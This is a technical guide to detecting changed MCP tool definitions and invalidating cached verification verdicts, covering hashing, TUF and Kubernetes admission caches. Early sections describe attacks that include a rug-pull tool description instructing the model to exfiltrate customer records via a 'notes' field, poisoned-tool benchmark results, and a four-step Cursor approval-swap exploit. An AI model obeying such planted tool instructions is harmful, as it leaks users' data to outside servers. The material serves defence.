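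### How a tool changes after approval

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July specification, gives each tool definition a name, a description and a schema listing its input parameters and their types. A definition can also include a display title, icons, a schema for results, and annotations, which are claims about how the tool behaves. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool and what to send. The specification allows the list of tools to change.

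Suppose the reviewer approves track_parcel on Monday, when its only input is a parcel number. On Thursday the delivery firm, or an intruder on its server, adds a text input called "notes" and an instruction in the tool's description for the model to look up the customer with search_orders first and copy the result into "notes". If the model complied, the delivery firm's server would receive records from the company's database, although nobody had changed the local server or the plugin.

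Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes two related attacks, in which a server returns to an older version with known flaws or adds capabilities in steps so small that each looks harmless. A reviewer who compares each new definition only with the last approved one could miss a gradual change, so the company should also show the reviewer how it differs from the original definition.

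Planted instructions of this kind can work. Acharya and Gupta cite MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools on 45 real servers, in which the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. o1-mini is from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

### Hashing each definition

The company can detect these changes by storing a digest of every definition at approval. The reviewer:

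1. Fetches the complete list from its beginning, with credentials that have the same permissions as the nodes'.
2. Writes each definition in a fixed form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spacing, and hashes it.
3. Reads the definitions and stores a verdict for each approved digest, along with the server's address.

Each time a client fetches the list, it:

1. Hashes every definition in the same way before the model sees any of them.
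2. Gives the model only the tools whose address, name and digest match an approval.
3. Withholds the others, including new tools, and sends them to the reviewer with the old text for comparison.

The fixed form prevents false alarms. Servers send definitions as JSON, a text format in which the same content can have different spacing or field order, so without the fixed form a routine server update could change every digest. The client should leave the text inside the fields unchanged, because invisible characters in a description also reach the model. The specification recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time, but a client that hashes each tool separately doesn't depend on this and can also tell which tool changed.

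The digest must cover every field, not just the description. For example, an x-mcp-header setting in the input schema makes the client copy a parameter's value into an HTTP header, which proxies and load balancers can read. A server could add this setting to expose a customer number to them without changing the description. Annotations matter if the client acts on them, for instance by skipping confirmation for a tool marked read-only. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The digest covers only an icon's URL, so the image can change without changing the digest.

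The reviewer needs credentials that match the nodes' because a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions. The specification forbids lists that vary by connection, but a malicious server could still send the reviewer a clean list and the nodes an altered one. The comparison therefore has to run on the nodes, or on a gateway that all their traffic passes through.

Before July 2026, a client began each session with a handshake and could conveniently compare tool definitions then. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and sessions. Each request now stands alone, so the client should compare definitions every time it fetches a tool list. If the two servers offered 20 tools with definitions of 2 KB each, hashing them all at the *Modelstamp* speed would take about 0.1 ms.

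### Change notices and cached lists

A client receives notices of changes only if it requests them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), it opens a long-lived stream and lists the kinds of notice it is requesting, and the server replies with the kinds it will send. The client should check that reply, because the server may not support notices about tools. Even if it does, the protocol only recommends that it send one after a change. If the connection breaks, the server doesn't resend missed notices, so the client should subscribe again and fetch the tool list.

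The notice also comes from the party the company is checking. In the official Python library, the server's developer calls a function to announce that the tools have changed, and a dishonest developer can leave out the call. The company should fetch and compare the list as soon as it receives a notice, but the absence of a notice doesn't show that the tools are unchanged.

Each list comes with a caching period called its time to live. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this a hint, since the server may change its tools before the time runs out. If the server sends a notice that the list has changed, the cached copy becomes stale immediately. Clients don't have to follow the hint, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains, and the Python library sets it to zero unless the server's developer chooses another value.

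A cached list does little harm if the company has approved it. Suppose node 17 fetches the approved list at 10:00 and caches it for five minutes, and the delivery firm adds its planted sentence at 10:01. Until 10:05 the model reads the old text, so the new sentence can't influence it. If the program has changed too, a call might fail or produce something unexpected, but fetching the list again wouldn't reveal the new code.

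The company must not treat the time to live as the duration of its approval. The server sets this value, and the specification requires only that it not be negative, so a server could ask clients to keep a list for a year. The client may also use an old list when a fetch fails, which is acceptable if every definition still matches an approval the company hasn't withdrawn.

Caching can confuse the comparison in two ways. If a server marks its list as public, a gateway can store one copy and serve it to many users. The node should compare the definitions after they leave the gateway, in case somebody altered that copy. Long lists also arrive in pages, which clients may cache separately, so the combined list can have gaps or duplicates if the tools change between fetches. A client that finds a tool missing should fetch the whole list again before raising an alarm.

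### CVE-2025-54136: an approval tied to a name

A flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, shows what goes wrong when an approval doesn't depend on the content being approved. A software project could include a settings file listing MCP servers, each with a name, a command for Cursor to run on the developer's machine, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the developer to approve each entry the first time it appeared.

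Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name alone. The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, describe an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command to a shared repository.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives remote control of the machine.
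4. Cursor runs the new command without asking, and does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

The researchers demonstrated the attack with a working example. Cursor's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54136 (GCVE-0-2025-54136)* (2025), confirms that an attacker could silently swap an approved command in version 1.2.4 and earlier. The advisory doesn't explain what Cursor compared, so the detail about the name relies on Check Point's analysis.

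According to the advisory, the attacker needed either write access to a branch that the victim used, in a repository with an already approved server, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. GitHub scored the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 8.8. The scores differ because GitHub's is based on an attacker who needs high privileges and the database's on one who needs only low privileges. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

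Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered the approval prompt again. Developers may now see an occasional needless prompt, but Cursor no longer has to determine which changes are harmless.

In Plugin4Shell, the agents had an identifier for the approved content but didn't check it. Cursor's approval wasn't linked to the content at all.

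Comparing the whole entry does not check the program that the command starts. In Check Point's demonstration, the altered entry ran a separate file called shell.bat. If a developer approves an entry that runs a script in the project, an attacker with write access could later edit the script without changing the entry. An entry that starts an unpinned package has the same weakness. Charikov and colleagues report new prompts only for changes to the configuration. For a local server, the company should therefore approve the program's digest as well as the command.

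### A signed record for each tool

Acharya and Gupta's framework, MCPShield, which they published in April 2026, would have each server publish a signed record for every tool:

record = Sign(H(definition), version, timestamp, dependencies)

The server signs the record with its private key. The last item is a digest of the tool's dependency tree, meaning the libraries it uses and the libraries that those use in turn. Before each call, the client would make four checks:

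| Check | What it would catch | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Test the signature with the server's public key | A record that somebody without the key forged or altered | The owner keeps the key safe |
| Compare the definition's digest with the approved one | A new description, input or annotation | The client has a recent copy of the definition |
| Confirm that the version number hasn't gone down | A return to an older version with known flaws | The server reports its version honestly |
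| Compare the dependency digest with known good values | A compromised library | The server computes the digest honestly |

None of the four checks uses the timestamp, so a client that wants to reject old records has to set its own age limit.

The second check supports a property that Acharya and Gupta call tool integrity. For every call to a tool t, at any step i:

definition at step i of t = approved definition of t

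A client can provably verify that tool definitions have not changed since approval by hashing each definition at approval and comparing hashes before each call. The stated bound on the work is the number of steps multiplied by the number of tools, but the real work is smaller, with one hash per tool at approval and one per call.

The proof assumes the client has the current definition whenever it makes a call. Under MCP, a call returns the tool's result but not its definition, so the client would have to fetch the tool list before every call or rely on its last copy. Checking that copy is enough to protect the model from text planted in a definition, because the model reads that copy.

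The record contains no digest of the server's own code, so the delivery firm could rewrite track_parcel, keep its version number and libraries, and pass all four checks. Acharya and Gupta list this as an open problem. They expect a solution to need reproducible builds, formal specifications of what tools do, and monitoring while the tools run. Adding a code digest to the record wouldn't be enough for a remote customer, who has no copy of the code to hash.

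Acharya and Gupta haven't implemented or tested MCPShield. Their estimate that the signed records would take less than 2 ms per call is based on timings for existing components. Their claim that MCPShield would cover 91% of threats comes from comparing its design with a list of 23 types of attack and counting 21 as covered. The July specification has no signature field in its tool definitions, so the company could use the scheme only if the delivery firm agreed to publish its records in some other way.

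### One check when a request enters

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that runs its check less often. The system is for agents that accept requests from other organizations. Before the agent's model runs, a program outside the model compares three things with approved values: the model in use, the function behind the agent's search tool, and the SHA-256 digest of the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.

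In their simulation, this check runs once, when a request first enters. The program doesn't check agents that receive the request later, whether in another office or another organization. Nguyen and Husain tested three changes to an agent's setup:

| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
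| Somebody replaces the search tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from up to 75 trials, with five models, five wordings of the attack and three repetitions. Without the check, an attack failed only if the model didn't comply. The replacement model performed its task, so nothing stopped that attack.

The 100% result for the search tool is less reassuring than it looks, because the program identifies the tool by its module and function names, not by its code. The poisoned tool in the test must therefore have had a different name. If an attacker edited the original function in place, both names would stay the same and the check would pass. Identifying the tool by a digest of the function's code would fix this weakness, which Cursor shares.

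The simulation also ran all eight organizations in one process on one machine, so it didn't test a tool server on a network. The checking program shares a process with the agent and relies on what the host reports, so an intruder who controls the host could report the approved values. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package with a stricter design, in which a caller whose identity token lists an approved setup sends a signed report of its own setup with each request. Their results come from the simulation, not from this package.

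Checking more than once would add little delay. The comparison took 0.2 microseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to compute the prompt's digest. The same system already enforces permission rules at every tool call, which takes about 24 microseconds including the log entry, and it could have repeated the comparison there. If Acharya and Gupta's estimate is right, their signed records would add less than 60 ms to a request with 30 tool calls.

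| Design | What it compares | When | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor up to 1.2.4 | The entry's name | When a project opens | A working attack by Charikov and colleagues |
| Cursor 1.3 | The whole entry | After any change to it | Check Point's tests of the fix |
| Acharya and Gupta's signed records | Definition, version and dependencies | Before each call | A proof and estimated times, with no implementation |
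| Nguyen and Husain's simulation | Model, tool names and prompt | Once, when a request enters | Simulated attacks on five models |

### The two servers in the example

The company approves the local server by its container image's digest and keeps the start command in its own configuration. The image contains all the libraries, so the digest covers them too. The node still hashes the tool definitions, because a server can load its descriptions from a database or a web address instead of its code. For the remote server, the company stores the address, the approved digests and the permissions that its credentials grant.

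| Event | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| The owner rewrites a tool's description | The new image has no approval, so the node doesn't start it | The digest differs at the next fetch, and the client withholds the tool |
| The owner changes the code but not the description | The new image has no approval | No check fails |
| A new tool appears in the list | The client withholds it until a reviewer approves it | The client withholds it until a reviewer approves it |
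| The server changes a definition and sends no notice | The digest differs at the next fetch | The digest differs at the next fetch |
| The server's owner sells the business | The approved image stays the same | No check fails |
| The tool calls another online service, which changes | No check fails | No check fails |

The last row also applies to the local server, because unchanged code can still depend on something outside it. If search_orders used an outside translation service, that service could change the results even though the image still matched its digest. The company can avoid this by blocking the local server's network access to everything except the order database.

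### When the company can't check the code

A contract can require the delivery firm to announce changes to its program in advance, keep an approved version available at a fixed address for some period, report break-ins and allow an outside audit. These terms give the firm a reason to avoid unannounced changes but don't prevent them. The company needs evidence to enforce the contract, so it should log its calls, the results and the definitions it received. Signed tool records would help because the firm couldn't easily deny publishing them.

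The firm could also offer hardware attestation of the running program, and the company could compare the reported digest with that of a version an auditor had examined. The auditor would have to match the source code to the running program, and the attestation wouldn't cover the database or other services the program relies on.

The company can limit what the tool may do without the firm's help. Acharya and Gupta's framework includes a permission token that names one tool, the parameter values it may receive, the type of operation and an expiry time. For track_parcel, the company could allow only one parameter, a 12-digit number. Even if a planted instruction led the model to try to send customer records, the client would refuse the call.

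The framework also has rules for pairs of tools, since tools that are harmless alone can cause damage together. Acharya and Gupta's example is a tool that reads files followed by one that sends email. For the company, the limit on the parameter is more useful than a pair rule because it lets only the parcel number through. A rule forbidding any call to the delivery firm's server after search_orders in the same task would also block a legitimate request to find a customer's latest order and track it.

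Results need limits too, because text from the server goes to the model. The specification recommends that clients validate structured results against the tool's output schema. The company can write its own stricter schema that accepts only a date and one of five status words, so the server can't send the model free text. A server may also answer a call by asking for more information, such as a username, and the client should refuse such requests during track_parcel calls.

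In Nguyen and Husain's tests, a rule against writing to another organization's records raised the share of these attacks that failed from 16% to 71%, and a rule against processing the same transaction twice raised it from 15% to 75%. Some attacks still succeeded because a rule applies only to calls that match its conditions. For example, the second rule checks the transaction number, which some models left out of their write. A limit that lists what a call may contain avoids this problem because the client refuses anything else. But the delivery firm's server could still return a wrong date in the correct format.

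## Discarding cached verdicts after a change

The example company now stores verdicts on its weights, its plugin, the local server's image and the tool definitions of both servers. When an input to a verdict changes, the company has to learn of the change, find the verdicts that depended on the old input, and keep 40 nodes from using them.

### Which records each event affects

| Event | Input that changed | How the verifier learns of it | Records to discard |
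|---|---|---|---|
| An artifact gets new bytes | Digest | It computes a digest that has no verdict | The file's cached digest |
| The company edits its policy | Policy | The company made the edit and can announce it | Every verdict under the old policy |
| A developer corrects the verifier | Verifier code | A security advisory or release notes | Every verdict from the faulty versions |
| The model team replaces its key on schedule | Trust roots | The team announces the new key | None, if the company still accepts the old key for old signatures |
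| The company revokes a stolen key | Revocation state | A new revocation list | Every verdict that counted a signature from that key |
| Somebody finds that an artifact is malicious | Evidence | A scanner's maker, a registry or a researcher reports it | Every pass for that digest, in every service |
| A dependency changes or turns out to be malicious | Digest or evidence | A new lockfile, or a report about the dependency | Every pass for an artifact that contains the bad version |

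After an update, the company may want to keep the cached verdict on the old bytes so that it can return to version 7 of the model if version 8 has problems.

A fix to the verifier is harder to handle because it corrects only future checks. Miggo's *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a library for secure software updates. According to Miggo's automated analysis, releases before 0.3.0 did not compare new metadata with the versions they had already received, so old metadata could pass as current. As with the sigstore-go flaw, a company that upgraded would still have to find and discard the passes that the faulty releases issued.

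The verifier's own working files may need clearing too. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-2888* reports that a similar library, tough, stored the wrong metadata when somebody tried to return it to an older state, and its next update failed until the cache was cleared. If a verifier received revocation notices through such a library, the same fault would stop them from arriving.

After a signing key is stolen, the company might want to keep the verdicts on artifacts that the team signed before the theft. An entry in a public log or a timestamp from an independent service can identify those artifacts, provided the company knows when the theft happened. The date inside a signature isn't reliable evidence, because the thief can write any date. If the company doesn't know when the key was stolen, the safe course is to discard every verdict that relied on it.

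When an artifact turns out to be malicious, the company has to delete its cached pass and add its digest to a list of blocked digests that the policy checks. Suppose a scanner found nothing in a plugin at 06:00 and a researcher reports it as malware at 15:00. If the company only deletes the pass, the verifier will re-evaluate the plugin at the next start, find the same signature and clean scan report, and issue another pass.

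StellaOps' *Provcache OCI Attestation Verification Guide* documents a cached security decision that records which edition of the vulnerability data the scanner used. The guide warns that the record won't include vulnerabilities found after the image was uploaded, and offers a command that compares the record with current data. In the guide's sample record, the decision dates from December 2025 and expires a day later, but the vulnerability data is labelled as the last week of 2024. Although this is probably a mistake in the sample, a verifier that checked only the expiry time would accept the record.

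Verdicts are stored by artifact, so the company also needs an index that finds artifacts by dependency. If version 2.3 of report-tools turns out to be malicious, for example, the company has to find every artifact that contains it. A SLSA VSA won't help, because its optional dependency field only counts how many dependencies reached each level, without naming them. The company needs to store a component list for each artifact and search those lists by the dependency's digest. The same index should link each base model to the adapters and merged models made from it.

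### Keys that stop matching

The simplest way to discard a record is to make sure that nobody finds it. The company can store each verdict under a cache key computed from the inputs:

cache key = H(artifact digest, policy digest, trust root digest, revocation list digest, verifier version)

When an administrator adds a rule to the policy, the policy digest changes, which changes the cache key. The next node to look up the weights finds nothing under the new key and requests a new evaluation. Nobody has to search for the old records, which can stay in the store for later audits.

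This works only if the node uses the current inputs. Node 17 computes the key from its own copies, so if it never received the new policy, it computes the old key and finds the old pass. The company can reduce this risk by having its verification service sign a short statement of the current digests, which each node fetches before it starts the model server. But an attacker could withhold that statement as well.

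Relying on a new verifier version to invalidate cached passes has a similar weakness. During a gradual upgrade from 4.2 to 4.3, nodes still running 4.2 keep accepting the passes it issued. If 4.3 crashes and the company returns to 4.2, all the old passes match again. If 4.2 has a security flaw, the company should also set a minimum verifier version, and nodes should reject records from earlier versions.

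The cache key can't easily include the evidence, because the node would have to fetch the current scan reports to compute their digest, and a cached verdict is meant to avoid that work. A list of blocked digests solves this if the list's own digest goes into the key along with the revocation list.

### Deletion on notice, with expiry behind it

A verifier can also delete records when it receives notice of a change. Portkey's *Cache Behavior* describes how this works in an AI gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and models. Every minute, the gateway queries a central service for objects, such as API keys, settings and guardrails, that have changed since its last successful query. It deletes its stored copy of each one and fetches the new version when a request next needs it. The copies also expire after seven days.

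Because each gateway asks for all changes since its last successful request, one that loses its connection for ten minutes gets the missed changes when it reconnects. If the central service instead sent each notice once, a gateway that was offline at that moment would keep the old copy until it expired.

A revocation notice can also arrive during a check. Suppose the verifier starts checking the weights at 13:59:59 against the old revocation list. The notice arrives at 14:00:00, and the verifier deletes the stored pass. At 14:00:02 the check finishes, and the verifier stores a new pass based on the old list. To prevent this, each record should include the version of the list the verifier used, and nodes should refuse any record whose version is older than the latest they know of.

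Without notices, an old record lasts until it expires. According to Ory's *Cache*, a revoked API key continues to pass Ory's checks until its cache entry expires. The sample configuration keeps entries for five minutes. Expiry should remain in place even when notices normally work, because it limits the damage when a missing notice goes undetected.

### Detecting withheld news with The Update Framework

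An attacker who controls the network between node 17 and the verification service could keep a revocation from reaching the node by sending the node yesterday's list. That list has a valid signature, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything.

The Update Framework, often called TUF, is a specification for software update systems that deals with this problem. It divides the signing among four roles:

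| Role | What it signs | What a client learns |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys accepted for the other roles | Whose signatures count |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files, and which other signers may approve files | Which files it may install |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets metadata | Which versions belong together |
| Timestamp | The digest, size and version of the snapshot | Which snapshot is current |

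Each role can require signatures from several keys. The root keys stay offline, while an automated process regularly uses the timestamp key. An attacker who stole only the timestamp key could keep telling clients that an old snapshot is current, but could not approve a file.

The company could run such a repository for its models, with the targets role delegating the name "assistant" to the model team's key. To revoke that key at 14:00, the targets signers publish new metadata without the delegation. The steps that follow are:

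1. The targets metadata goes from version 11 to 12, and no longer accepts the model team's key.
2. The snapshot goes from version 30 to 31 and lists targets version 12.
3. The timestamp metadata gets a new signature and contains the digest of snapshot 31.
4. At its next poll, node 17 downloads the timestamp file, sees a new snapshot, and fetches the rest.

If an attacker sends snapshot 30 after node 17 has received snapshot 31, the node rejects it because the version went down. This is a rollback attack. If the attacker combines snapshot 31 with targets version 11, the node detects that the versions don't belong together. The specification calls this a mix-and-match attack. If the attacker keeps sending the 13:59 timestamp file, the node can't detect the attack at first, because everything in the file is genuine. But the timestamp metadata expires soon, and the node then detects that it is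 no longer receiving current metadata. The specification calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

The framework also defends against an attacker who raises the version numbers so far that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. That attack would prevent clients from receiving further revocations.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signatures heartbeats and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the framework because they address a narrow threat. That may be fair for software updates, but a cache of verdicts depends on receiving notice of withdrawals, so a freeze is one of the main threats to it.

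A node that has been switched off for weeks will have expired metadata when it starts, but it doesn't have to start over. VMware describes a test in which a client with an expired local timestamp file refreshed successfully and ended with the new versions.

### Challenges, timestamps and epochs

TUF gives the node current information about artifacts. The company also needs current information about the nodes, since a node could present an old report of its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document (RFC 9334) from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, describes three ways to establish freshness. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier judges it and issues a result, and a relying party acts on that result. In the example, node 17 is the attester, the company's verification service is the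 verifier, and the load balancer, which distributes customers' requests among the nodes, could be the relying party.

With timestamps, the verifier subtracts the time in the evidence from its own clock:

time of result − time of evidence < threshold

The parties' clocks must roughly agree, and the threshold must allow for the difference between them. The parties also need a secure way to set the clocks, because an intruder who can set one back can make expired results valid again.

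A challenge, or nonce, doesn't need matching clocks, because each party only measures intervals on its own clock. Since a fresh report can contain an old measurement, the verifier adds the age that the node reports for the measurement:

(time of result − time the nonce was sent) + (time of evidence − time of measurement) < threshold

Suppose the service sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and issues its result at 12:00:02, and the node reports that the kernel hashed the weights six hours before the node signed the evidence. The sum is six hours and two seconds, so a service with a one-hour threshold rejects the evidence even though it arrived within two seconds of the challenge. The formula works only if the service trusts the node to report the measurement's age honestly.

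An epoch is a period that starts when a distributor broadcasts a new identifier to everyone. The node puts the current identifier into its evidence, and receivers accept the evidence if the identifier matches theirs. Receivers may also accept the previous identifier for a while, because the broadcast doesn't reach everyone at once. If a new epoch starts every ten minutes, a result from the previous epoch could be almost 20 minutes old.

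| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Roughly matching clocks | An intruder may change a clock |
| Challenges | An extra exchange of messages, and a memory of recent nonces | More load when many nodes restart together |
| Epochs | A distributor that reaches everyone | Coarse limits on age |

Challenges are common in practice. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to send a nonce to a machine that requests a certificate, so that the issuer can tell whether the attached evidence is new.

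A result also ages after the verifier issues it. RFC 9334 warns that the relying party must not allow continued use beyond the period in which it considers the result fresh. If the result has an expiry time, the relying party should check it against the clock at each operation, even on a connection that is already open.

### How Kubernetes admission tools cache image checks

Companies that package weights as container images can check them at admission, and several tools cache the results. The tools' default cache lifetimes differ by a factor of several hundred.

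| Tool | What the key contains | Default lifetime | Does a policy edit end the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyverno | Parts of the policy and the image reference | 60 minutes | Yes |
| Ratify | The image reference | 10 seconds in version 1.2 | No, the old record can match until it expires |
| Sigstore policy-controller | The image, the policy's identifier and its resource version | No cache unless a developer supplies one | Yes, for edits to the policy object itself |

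Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, stores only successful checks, up to 1,000 of them, according to its *Verify Images* documentation. The code for version 1.14, in pkg.go.dev's *imageverifycache* (2025), stores each pass by policy, rule and image. Kyverno does not detect changes to the image or its signature in the registry until the entry expires.

After a key is revoked, how long a stored pass lasts depends on where the company keeps its keys. Kyverno's policies can contain the public key as text, so removing the model team's key changes the policy, which ends the stored pass at once. If the company instead deleted the signature from the registry, the pass could last for the rest of its one-hour lifetime.

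Ratify verifies images for Gatekeeper, an admission controller that can ask outside programs for data. Ratify's documentation for version 1.4 says that the stored response should be "very short lived", and the default in version 1.2's code is ten seconds (pkg.go.dev, 2024). Gatekeeper then stores Ratify's answer again, for three minutes by default, according to Gatekeeper's *External Data*, which covers version 3.18. With these defaults, an answer could be up to 3 minutes and 10 seconds old when Gatekeeper uses it. Because Gatekeeper stores the answer and not its own decision, an edit to Gatekeeper's rules applies to the next request, while an edit to Ratify's policy has to wait until the stored answers expire.

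Ratify also caches the list of signatures attached to each image for a separate period that the operator sets, so even a new evaluation can use an old list. By default, each Ratify process keeps its cache in its own memory, so two copies of Ratify can return different results for the same image until the older record expires. Operators who run several copies can use a shared Redis database instead.

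The Sigstore project's policy-controller has the most careful cache key, which combines the image with the policy's identifier and resource version. According to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev, this combination fixes one point in time, which prevents the use of outdated results. Kubernetes changes an object's resource version at every edit. The cache can also store errors, so a developer can keep failures for a different length of time than passes.

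However, Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* shows that a policy can refer to other objects, such as a trust root with the accepted keys or a ConfigMap with the rules. Editing those objects doesn't change the policy's resource version. Unless the controller handles such edits separately, a cache that uses this version to detect policy changes could return a pass that relied on a key the administrator has just removed. The company can avoid this by also editing the policy whenever it changes one of those objects.

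The controller can follow a TUF repository and update its keys automatically. On a cluster without a connection to that repository, somebody has to bring in new keys by hand, and revocations don't reach the cluster until then.

Chainguard's *Enable Annotation-based Caching* describes a related product's cache, which is stored on the workload. The record contains the image's digest, the policy's identifier and resource version, and a signature. The signature should prevent people who can edit the workload from forging a passing verdict.

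Other tools expire cached results after a short time. SUSE's *Signature verifier policies* gives a lifetime of 60 seconds for both downloaded signatures and verification results. Sysdig's *Image Signature Validation Policy* gives 15 minutes and warns that the cache holds rejections as well as approvals, so the controller may keep rejecting an image for that long after a team adds its missing signature. Both documents recommend starting containers from a digest instead of a tag.

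### The company revokes a signer at 14:00

Suppose the company discovers at 14:00 that a thief has the model team's key, and revokes it. The verifier last passed the weights at 13:30. The model server on node 17 restarts at 14:20. The result depends on the design:

| Design | Restart at 14:20 | When the weights can no longer start |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pass found by digest alone, without expiry | Starts | Never |
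| Stored pass that lasts 60 minutes | Starts | 14:30 |
| Cache key includes the revocation list, which nodes fetch every minute | Refuses | 14:01 |
| Deletion on notice, with a poll every minute | Refuses | 14:01, or later on nodes that miss a poll |
| No stored pass, but a revocation list from 06:00 that lasts 24 hours | Starts | 06:00 the next day |
| Admission check only | Starts, if only the container restarts | When Kubernetes replaces the workload and the check uses the new list |

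The row without a stored pass shows that repeating the check at every start doesn't help if the check uses old information. Node 17 would hash all 140 GB, verify the signature and load the weights, because its list doesn't contain the stolen key.

In the last row, the 40 running copies continue because an admission controller acts only when somebody asks Kubernetes to create or change a workload, and nobody does at 14:00. When a container crashes, the node restarts it within the existing workload without a new admission request. Sysdig says its signature policy doesn't yet support workloads that are already running.

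Even a perfect check at each start removes the running copies slowly. The 40 nodes restart five times a day, or once every 4.8 hours each. If the restarts are evenly spread, about eight nodes restart every hour:

| Time | Nodes still running the weights |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | 40 |
| 15:00 | 32 |
| 16:24 | 20 |
| 18:48 | 0 |

This would be too slow if the weights themselves were malicious. The company should then look up which nodes run that digest and stop them all at once. It also has to make sure its own rules allow this. A controller that rejects every change to a workload with a bad image would also reject a request to run fewer copies of it. Sigstore's policy-controller makes an exception for such requests.

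A stolen key doesn't change weights that the team signed months earlier, so stopping the nodes would cause an outage without removing anything harmful. The company can leave them running, compare their digests with a copy of the manifest that the thief couldn't have altered, and have the team sign the same manifest with a new key. If the team finishes by 15:30, about 12 nodes will have failed to restart, and they can start again as soon as the verifier issues a new pass. If nobody signs, the service will have no nodes left by 18:48.

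The company can automatically stop copies that are already running by applying the rule from RFC 9334 about continued use. The load balancer could send requests only to nodes that hold a result less than ten minutes old. After the revocation, the verification service would stop renewing the results, and by 14:10 no node with the revoked signature would receive requests. But if the verification service were down for more than ten minutes, all 40 nodes would stop receiving requests.

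### When the revocation service doesn't answer

The Update Framework requires a client to detect that it can't get updates, but leaves the response to the application. The company has to choose whether a node that can't get a current revocation list may start.

If nodes start even when the revocation service doesn't respond, an attacker with a stolen key can defeat its revocation just by blocking one network connection, which is often easier than forging a signature. Another argument for refusing to start is that operators notice a node that won't start sooner than a warning in a log.

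The argument for allowing a start is that network faults and expired certificates are common, while a theft that coincides with a blocked connection is rare. In the example service, refusing to start nodes during an hour-long outage would keep about eight of them from restarting and leave 80% of the capacity. After a power cut that restarts all 40 nodes, refusing would stop the whole service until the revocation service returned. If the revocation service ran in the same data centre, its return might depend on the same repairs.

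The two sides are closer than they seem because a node usually has a recent list, which it can accept up to a fixed age. If the limit is six hours and every node has a fresh list when an outage begins, an outage shorter than six hours won't prevent any restarts. An attacker who blocks the connection can keep a node relying on an outdated list for at most six hours.

The node can also treat a restart differently from a new installation. If the weights passed yesterday and their digest is unchanged, the only risk an old revocation list adds is that they have been revoked since. New weights have no earlier pass to rely on, and an attacker may be trying to introduce them during the outage. The company can therefore allow the restart and refuse the new weights.

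How much the service needs the component also matters. The service can't answer without its weights, but it can run without a plugin for an hour. Refusing the plugin or the remote tool server does little harm, so the company can leave them out until the list is current again.

In some tools, this choice is a setting that is easy to overlook. A Gatekeeper rule can change a workload using data from an outside program, for example by replacing a tag with a digest. If the program returns an error, the request fails by default. The Ignore option lets the workload through unchanged, so a tag would stay a tag. The UseDefault option inserts a fixed value, and the example in Gatekeeper's documentation would replace the company's image with "busybox:latest", a small general-purpose image under a tag that can move. Sigstore's policy-controller has a warning mode that admits images that fail a policy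 and only warns the person who deployed them. An administrator who turns it on during an outage should also set a time for turning it off, because people may forget to restore the check after the revocation service recovers.

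## How often to check again when nothing is known to have changed

A revocation or a policy edit is a reason to check again at once. On most days the company hears of neither, but a thief may have copied a key or a failing disk may have altered a weight file without anyone noticing. The company therefore has to decide how old a cached result it will accept when node 17 restarts.

### The cheap checks can run at every start

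Reading and hashing the 140 GB of weights takes about 431 s at the *Modelstamp* speed, but the other checks handle only a few kilobytes. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, reports timings for them on an ordinary eight-core machine. Verifying a signature took about 89 microseconds. Fetching a policy took 5 to 300 microseconds, depending on where the operator stored it, and combining several layers of policy took less than 100 microseconds. Even at the slowest figures, these checks take about half a millisecond per start, or 0.1 s for all 200 daily starts.

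These timings exclude the network delay when a node fetches the revocation list. The same paper gives a delay of 50 to 500 ms for remote calls. At 500 ms per start, the 200 daily starts would add 100 s of waiting a day. Keyless signatures need further network calls, but a node can avoid these calls by checking a VSA that the company signed with its own key.

The company can therefore run all the quick checks at every start, and mainly has to choose how often to hash the weights. The nodes can also repeat the quick checks while the model server runs. Repeating them once a minute on 40 nodes would make 57,600 checks a day and take less than 30 s of processor time in total.

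A policy that asks a language model to judge text, such as a plugin's instructions, is an exception. *Authenticated Workflows* gives 150 to 500 ms for such a check. That delay is acceptable, but the model may judge the same text differently on another day, so the company should run the check when the text changes and store the answer as evidence.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

If the company checks every T hours and something changes at a random moment, the next check comes T/2 hours later on average and T hours later at worst. For a stolen key, the company also has to add D, the time between the theft and the published revocation:

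average exposure = D + T/2

worst exposure = D + T

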